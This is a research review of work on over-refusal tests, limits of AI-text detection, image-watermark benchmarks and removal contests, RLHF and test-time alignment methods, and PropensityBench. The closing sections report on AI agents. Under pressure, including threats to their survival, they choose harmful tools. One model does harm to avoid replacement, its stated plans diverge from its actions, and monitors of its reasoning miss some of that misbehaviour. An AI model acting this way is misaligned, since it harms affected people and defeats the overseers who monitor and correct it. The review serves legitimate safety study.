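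Jordan's data don't settle whether the trade-off still exists. Haiku 4.5 refused 98.4% of HarmBench's harmful requests, the highest rate of the six models. It also refused more of PHTest's harmless prompts than any other model, which fits the 2024 pattern. But Jordan sent the harmful requests without jailbreaks. An and colleagues had used jailbreaks because blatant requests make it look easy for a model to be both safe and helpful.

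Other papers cite PHTest without using it. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), for example, lists it with XSTest and OR-Bench as earlier work, then studies refusals in classification tasks instead of chat.

### The dispute over detecting machine-written text

In March 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that detectors of machine-written text will fail as language models get better at imitating people. Their argument compares human and machine text using total variation distance (TV), which Zhang and colleagues also applied to an agent's action probabilities. TV is 0 if both sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 if they never produce the same text.

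A detector has a true positive rate, the share of machine texts it catches, and a false positive rate, the share of human texts it wrongly flags. However clever the detector is,

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

With a TV of 0.2, a detector that wrongly accuses 1% of human writers can catch at most 21% of machine texts. Adding up this limit over all false positive rates gives a bound on the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one:

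AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. A TV of 0.2 allows an AUROC of at most 0.68, and an AUROC of 0.9 needs a TV of about 0.55. Watermarking can avoid this problem by deliberately making machine text differ from human text.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied a month later. The team included Zhu, An and Huang. They accepted the bound but pointed out that it applies to one sample, while someone investigating a suspected bot on social media can read hundreds of its posts. For n independent samples from the same source, the relevant distance is the one between whole collections, which approaches 1 exponentially fast:

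TV of n samples = 1 − exp(−n·I + o(n))

The Chernoff information, I, measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart, and o(n) is a correction that matters less as n grows. If the distance for one sample is δ, the number of samples needed for a given AUROC grows in proportion to 1/δ², so halving the distance between human and machine text quadruples the number of samples needed.

Suppose, for example, that machine and human posts differ only in how often they contain a certain phrase, which appears in 60% of machine posts and 40% of human posts. TV is then 0.2, and checking one post for the phrase gives an AUROC of 0.6. Counting how many posts contain the phrase raises the AUROC to about 0.92 with 25 posts and more than 0.99 with 100.

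The calculation assumes that the samples are independent. Posts on one topic, or sentences in one essay, repeat the same habits and subject matter, so each adds less information than an independent sample would. Chakraborty and colleagues' main theorem makes this assumption, but they also derived a version for dependent samples. All the samples must also come from one source, which isn't true of an account that posts both human and machine text.

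The theorem also concerns the best possible detector, which compares the exact probability of a text under the human source with its probability under the machine source. Nobody knows the human probability, so no real detector can make this comparison exactly. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore tested existing detectors on news, reviews and other text, with generators ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2. They found that detection improved with longer text.

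The two results are compatible. The reply is more useful for detecting a bot that posts all day, but the original bound still applies when a teacher has only a single essay. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) makes much the same distinction, and leaves open how to improve detection when no further samples are available. *Securing Large Language Models* (2024), a review of security risks, cites both results. Other researchers therefore noticed the reply, but the citation isn't evidence that anyone built a detector from it.

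### WAVES: testing image watermarks

Before 2024, researchers tested their image watermarks against different attacks and with different measures, so their results were hard to compare. An, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *WAVES*, put three watermarks through the same 26 attacks on three sets of images. The watermarks represent three places to hide a signal:

- StegaStamp uses a neural network to add the signal to a finished image.
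- Stable Signature changes the decoder, the part of an image generator that turns its internal representation into pixels.
- Tree-Ring puts a pattern into the random noise from which the generator starts.

The attacks fall into three classes. Distortions are ordinary edits such as cropping, rotation, blur and compression. Regeneration uses another generative model to rebuild the image. Adversarial attacks make small, calculated pixel changes to mislead the detector, much like the state perturbations used against RL agents.

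WAVES sets each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flags one unmarked image in 1,000, then measures what share of the marked images it still detects. AUROC is less useful here because a detector can have a high one and still miss most marked images at such a strict threshold. WAVES also measures how much an attack damages the image, since an attack that ruins the image has little value. It combines eight measures of image quality into one damage score, scaled so that a tenth of all attacked images fall below 0.1 and a tenth above 0.9.

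The table shows the percentage of marked images detected after six of the attacks, averaged over the strengths tested.

| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp | Damage to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 93 | 79 | 100 | 0.26–0.28 |
| Rotation | 38 | 59 | 36 | 0.62–0.65 |
| Blur | 56 | 0 | 41 | 1.20–1.22 |
| One regeneration by a diffusion model | 61 | 0 | 94 | 0.30–0.33 |
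| Adversarial, using the generator's own encoder | 45 | 100 | 100 | 0.23–0.25 |
| Adversarial, using a substitute detector | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0.10–0.15 |

StegaStamp was the most robust overall, probably because its makers trained it to survive printing and photographing, but it can leave visible marks. Stable Signature fails under regeneration because its signal depends on one decoder, and regeneration rebuilds the image with a different one. Tree-Ring's detector has to work backwards from the image to the starting noise, so small changes that disturb the first step of that process can hide the pattern.

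An, Ding and colleagues described all three watermarks as relatively robust to distortions. That is generous given the figures for rotation, although rotation also lowered image quality a lot on their scale. They advised against using publicly available encoders and decoders, such as the one OpenAI's DALL·E 3 used, in image generators that carry a watermark.

The attackers in *WAVES* knew little about the watermark they faced. A watermark with a high score survives general-purpose attacks but might still fail against someone who has studied it.

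### The "Erasing the Invisible" contest

The group and its collaborators tested that harder case in *Erasing the Invisible*, a public contest at NeurIPS 2024. NeurIPS's page for the contest lists planned dates of 18 July to 31 October, and the organisers later extended the deadline to 7 November. According to the contest's own site, Erasing the Invisible (2024), WAVES inspired the contest and the prize pool was $7,000.

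Entrants had to remove invisible watermarks without spoiling the images. They knew nothing about the watermark in the black-box track, while in the beige-box track they knew which method had produced it but not its secret settings. Each track had 300 images, according to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), and the organisers again fixed the false positive rate at 0.1%. People checked the final rankings, which made it harder to win by exploiting a flaw in the automatic quality scores.

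In *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, Ding, An and colleagues reported that 298 teams made 2,722 submissions to the watermark-removal competition. The top five teams in each track removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images on average while keeping image quality high.

StegaStamp had ranked first in WAVES, with 94% detection after a regeneration, but the contest's winning team built an attack specifically for it. *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025), another entrant's paper, reports removing the watermark from all 150 test images with little loss of quality, but that entry placed only fifth. StegaStamp's robustness in WAVES seems to have depended partly on nobody having targeted it. The contest doesn't show that every watermark fails, because it tested particular methods and gave entrants months of repeated feedback that a real attacker might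 not get.

### How other researchers have used WAVES

The most substantial outside use of WAVES is in a competing benchmark, *WARP*, by Abud, Yakushev and colleagues (2026). They call WAVES "the first substantial benchmark" but criticise it for evaluating only three watermarks. They tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks, one of which, an adversarial change aimed at an encoder, comes from WAVES. They also lowered the false positive rate to 0.01%, a tenth of the WAVES level.

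Several earlier findings held at this larger scale. StegaStamp was still the most robust of the watermarks that work on finished images, and among the more visible. Many otherwise strong watermarks failed when the image was at an unusual angle, which supports a less favorable reading of the WAVES rotation results. Regeneration was again among the most destructive attacks.

Abud and colleagues concluded that only watermarks built into the generator reliably survive regeneration, and singled out two newer methods, Gaussian Shading and MaXsive. Yet Stable Signature is also built into the generator, and in WAVES one regeneration cut its detection rate to 0.1%. Survival evidently also depends on where in the generator the signal sits.

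WAVES has also been used to test a new watermark, *SpecGuard*, which hides a message in the fine detail of an image. Alam, Islam and colleagues (2025), of Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea, listed their robustness tests under the attack names that WAVES introduced, which is more than a passing citation. They reported that SpecGuard outperformed earlier watermarks, though they had an obvious interest in that result.

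Other papers cite WAVES without using it. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey, calls it the first comprehensive benchmark of its kind. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) credits it with standardising the measures for future attacks, but evaluates its own watermarks by the share of message bits recovered and a single measure of visual similarity. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) describes WAVES as related work but limits its own tests to routine processing, such as resizing and compression, because it measures whether a mark survives ordinary sharing rather than an attack.

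## Alignment during generation and tests of agents, from 2023

While An and Zhu were looking for prompts that make models fail, Chakraborty and Xu worked mainly on getting models to do what people want.

### PARL: keeping the reward model up to date

In standard RLHF, developers finish the reward model before they train the policy, but training changes what the policy does. Suppose people compare clips of a simulated robot that can only crawl. The reward model learns which crawl is better, and the policy improves until the robot runs. The reward model then has to score running, although people have only compared clips of crawling.

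In *PARL* (2023), Chakraborty, Huang and outside collaborators, including Dinesh Manocha and Amrit Singh Bedi, treated the two steps as one problem with two levels:

upper level: choose ν to maximise G(ν, θ*(ν))

lower level: θ*(ν) = the policy parameters that earn the most reward under r_ν

Here ν stands for the reward model's parameters, and G measures how well the resulting behaviour matches people's preferences. A change in ν affects G directly, and also indirectly through the policy:

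dG/dν = ∂G/∂ν + (dθ*/dν) · ∂G/∂θ*

Fitting the reward model on its own ignores the second term, which PARL includes. The team proved that their algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of updates, and reported that it outperformed existing methods on large robot control tasks.

### MaxMin-RLHF: users who want opposite things

RLHF with a single reward model also relies on people having broadly similar preferences. In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Chakraborty and colleagues proved that this method cannot align a model with people's preferences when those preferences are sufficiently diverse.

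For example, suppose 80% of users like long answers and 20% like short ones. The table gives each group's satisfaction with three kinds of answer.

| Answer | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.0 |
| Short | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.0 |
| Summary, then details | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

Of these users, 80% choose a long answer over a short one. A single reward model reproduces this by scoring the long answer 1.39 points higher, since σ(1.39) = 0.8. It would learn the same scores if every user mildly preferred long answers, so the scores don't show that a minority prefers short ones.

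Training a separate reward model for each group is not enough, because the developer still wants to release one language model. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore used the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which maximises the utility of whoever is worst off:

maximise over π: min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

D_KL measures how far the policy π has moved from the starting model π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. In the example, without the penalty, maximising the average gives long answers, while the max-min rule gives the summary with details.

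The rule ignores group size. It would make the same choice even if the minority were 1% of users, in which case long answers would have an average satisfaction of 0.99. It also requires scores that are comparable between groups, which preference data alone cannot provide. Adding 1 to all the minority's scores changes none of the minority's predicted choices, but it makes the long answer the max-min winner, with a score of 1.0 for both groups.

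*MPO* (2025) connects the rule to multi-objective RLHF, which maximises a weighted sum of several rewards. The lowest reward equals the weighted sum under the least favourable weights, so MaxMin-RLHF in effect chooses the weights as well as the policy. The paper argues that both approaches have practical limitations and proposes a post-processing method for mixing preferences instead.

### GenARM: a reward for every token

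MaxMin-RLHF gives everyone the same compromise. Test-time alignment can change the balance for each user, but ordinary reward models are poorly suited to it because they are trained to judge complete answers, while a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, made the reward model a language model too. Besides Huang and her students Xu, Zhu and An, the team included Udari Madhushani Sehwag, Alec Koppel and Sumitra Ganesh of JPMorgan. They defined the reward of an answer y to a request x as a sum over its tokens:

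r(x, y) = Σ_t log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here π_r is the reward model's probability for token y_t, given the request and the tokens before it. Training uses the usual comparisons between two answers and pushes the preferred answer's total above the other's. One model trained for harmlessness gave high scores to "respect" and "kind" and low scores to "ignore" and "cruel".

Writing the reward this way loses nothing in principle. Subtracting log Σ_z exp r(x, z), where z runs over all possible answers, turns any reward r(x, y) into a log-probability. The subtracted term depends only on the request x, so the difference in reward between any two answers stays the same.

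To generate text, GenARM adds the two models' log-probabilities:

log π(y_t | x, y_<t) = log π_base(y_t | x, y_<t) + (1/β) · log π_r(y_t | x, y_<t) − log Z_t

Z_t makes the probabilities sum to 1, and a smaller β gives the reward model more influence. Suppose a user asks how to deal with people who disagree, the answer so far is "You should", and only two tokens can come next.

| Next token | Base model | Reward model | Product | Result with β = 1 | Result with β = 0.5 |
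|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignore | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| respect | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The base model alone would probably have written "ignore". With guidance, "respect" becomes the likelier token.

The argument that nothing is lost applies to complete answers. GenARM rescales the probabilities at every token, which can give a different result. Suppose an answer can open with A or B, and both models give each opening a probability of 0.5. After A, the answer can end well or badly. The base model gives the bad ending a probability of 0.9, while the reward model gives it 0.1. After B, only one ending is possible. With β = 1, applying the formula to complete answers gives A a probability of about 15%, because the base model is likely to follow it with the bad ending. GenARM gives A 50%, because its first step ignores what the base model will probably write next.

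### Transfer Q* and the test results

Transfer Q*, a 2024 method by Chakraborty, Huang, Manocha, Bedi and others, looks ahead when choosing each token. It treats each token as an action and estimates Q, the expected reward after choosing it, by generating a continuation for each candidate token and scoring the result with an ordinary reward model. The continuations can come from a model aligned with a different reward, hence "transfer".

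Xu and colleagues compared four test-time methods with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model directly on people's comparisons of answers. GPT-4 judged the answers to 300 prompts. Among the test-time methods, ARGS applies an ordinary reward model to unfinished answers, and CARDS builds an answer from short segments, generating several versions of each and choosing between them.

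| Method | Wins against DPO (%) | Losses against DPO (%) | Seconds for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24 | 71 | 7.7 |
| Transfer Q* | 31 | 64 | 130.5 |
| CARDS | 38 | 54 | 87.1 |
| GenARM | 48 | 45 | 7.3 |

GenARM's three-point lead over DPO could be due to chance with only 300 prompts, so the two are effectively tied. The comparison with Transfer Q* is less fair because Xu and colleagues limited its continuations to 20 tokens to save time, so the reward model was still scoring unfinished answers. Longer continuations might have improved Transfer Q*'s answers but would have made it even slower.

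Xu and colleagues' most useful result is that a small reward model can guide much larger models. They trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters and used it to guide models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters from the same family, Tulu 2. On AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 test prompts, guidance beat DPO at the smallest size and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of the improvement that DPO achieved by training the large model itself. It also beat the simpler method of generating 16 complete answers and keeping the one with the highest reward.

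GenARM can combine several reward models by giving each a weight. In one example, a user asked how to post a tweet that looked as if it came from the president. A model trained only to be helpful gave instructions, and one trained only to be harmless refused. With equal weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM advised against impersonation but suggested a parody account.

Chakraborty and collaborators also applied test-time alignment to jailbreak defence in IMMUNE, and extended it in Collab to switch between several language models from token to token.

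### Costs of steering at test time

Generating each token requires running both models. This roughly doubles the computation if they are the same size, but adds only about a tenth when a 7-billion-parameter model guides one with 70 billion. Because fine-tuning is done once while guidance adds computation to every answer, fine-tuning may be cheaper for a heavily used model with fixed preferences. Guidance makes more sense when preferences vary between users or the base model is too large to train.

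GenARM also needs the base model's probabilities for every next token, which users of commercial chat models often cannot get. The base model and the reward model must divide text into the same tokens, and in the tests they always came from the same family.

The reward model's mistakes carry over into the answers. If the training data favoured confident answers over correct ones, guidance will push the base model towards confident answers. A small reward model may also score answers wrongly on subjects that the large model handles better. Xu and colleagues tested general preferences and left mathematical reasoning and coding for future work.

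### Later work based on GenARM

GenARM needs a separate reward model for each preference, so it requires more computation as the number of preferences grows. *PARM* (2025) replaces these models with a single one. Different parts of its parameters represent different preferences, and the method combines them according to how much weight the user gives each preference. *UniARM* (2026) builds on both GenARM and PARM and also aims to use a single reward model for several preferences.

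Both papers are full extensions of GenARM because they use its token-by-token reward formula and build on it. It is less clear how far PARM counts as outside adoption. Its first author, Lin, was not on the GenARM team, but others who worked on PARM may not have been independent of that team.

### PropensityBench: would an agent use a harmful tool?

An agent can do harm through its actions as well as its words. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) measures what a model would do if it had the means, whereas most tests of dangerous capabilities measure what it can do. Sehwag had moved to Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers. Shayan Shabihi, who shared first authorship, is a doctoral student at Maryland. Their co-authors were Huang, Xu (now listed at Netflix), and researchers from Google DeepMind and the universities of North Carolina and Texas.

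Each test works as follows:

1. The agent receives a task and two simulated tools that can both complete it. One is safe. The other is harmful, and the agent gets an explicit warning about its consequences.
2. Every valid call to the safe tool returns an error, with a message that blames the tool's software rather than the agent.
3. Messages put the agent under growing pressure. There are six kinds: shortage of time, money or other resources, the chance to gain power, a threat to the agent's own survival, and awareness of being evaluated.
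4. The score is the share of tests in which the agent uses the harmful tool.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies, modifies or deploys itself without human control. Combining each scenario with the six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks.

Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79.0% of tests, the highest rate among the models Sehwag and colleagues highlighted. OpenAI's o3 had the lowest. The researchers also gave harmful tools harmless-sounding names, for example by changing "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode", but kept the functions and warnings the same. This raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%, which suggests that the model was reacting largely to alarming words in the names.

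Because the safe tool never works, an agent can finish the task only by using the harmful one. The score therefore measures how readily an agent breaks a rule to finish its work. It is weak evidence of how often an agent would choose harm when a safe method works, which Sehwag and colleagues expected to be rare in well-trained models. The score also doesn't measure skill, because the harmful tool is simulated and works with a single call. They found little connection between a model's general ability and its score.

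### What Meta used the benchmark for

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta’s New Multimodal AI Model* (2026), a news item from UMIACS, the Maryland institute where Huang holds an appointment, said that Meta's own scientists tested the model on PropensityBench. Meta published the result in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, which instead says that Scale AI, the employer of the benchmark's first author, ran the test.

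Muse Spark chose the harmful tool in 24.5% of tests. Scale AI had not tested the three rival models that Meta used for comparison elsewhere, so Meta cited results for older models, GPT-5.2 (34.3%) and Gemini 3 Pro (52.9%).

Meta reported the PropensityBench score under "harm aversion", in a chapter on general model behaviour that goes beyond the catastrophic risks covered by its safety framework. The framework does cover loss of control, but Meta named two other behavioural tests for assessing that risk: MASK, which measures whether a model lies under pressure, and Agentic Misalignment, which measures whether an agent does harm to protect its goal or avoid replacement. In this account, Meta does not connect the PropensityBench score to its decision to release the model. Its launch announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), does not mention the benchmark.

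How safe a model appears can depend on the test. On Agentic Misalignment, Muse Spark took harmful actions in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. Muse Spark's PropensityBench score is good compared with those of older models, but it does not reveal this gap.

On the benchmark, Muse Spark's stated plans matched its actions only 55% of the time, and monitoring its written reasoning missed 25% of the cases in which it misbehaved. Meta concluded that watching an agent's actions may sometimes be more reliable than reading its reasoning.
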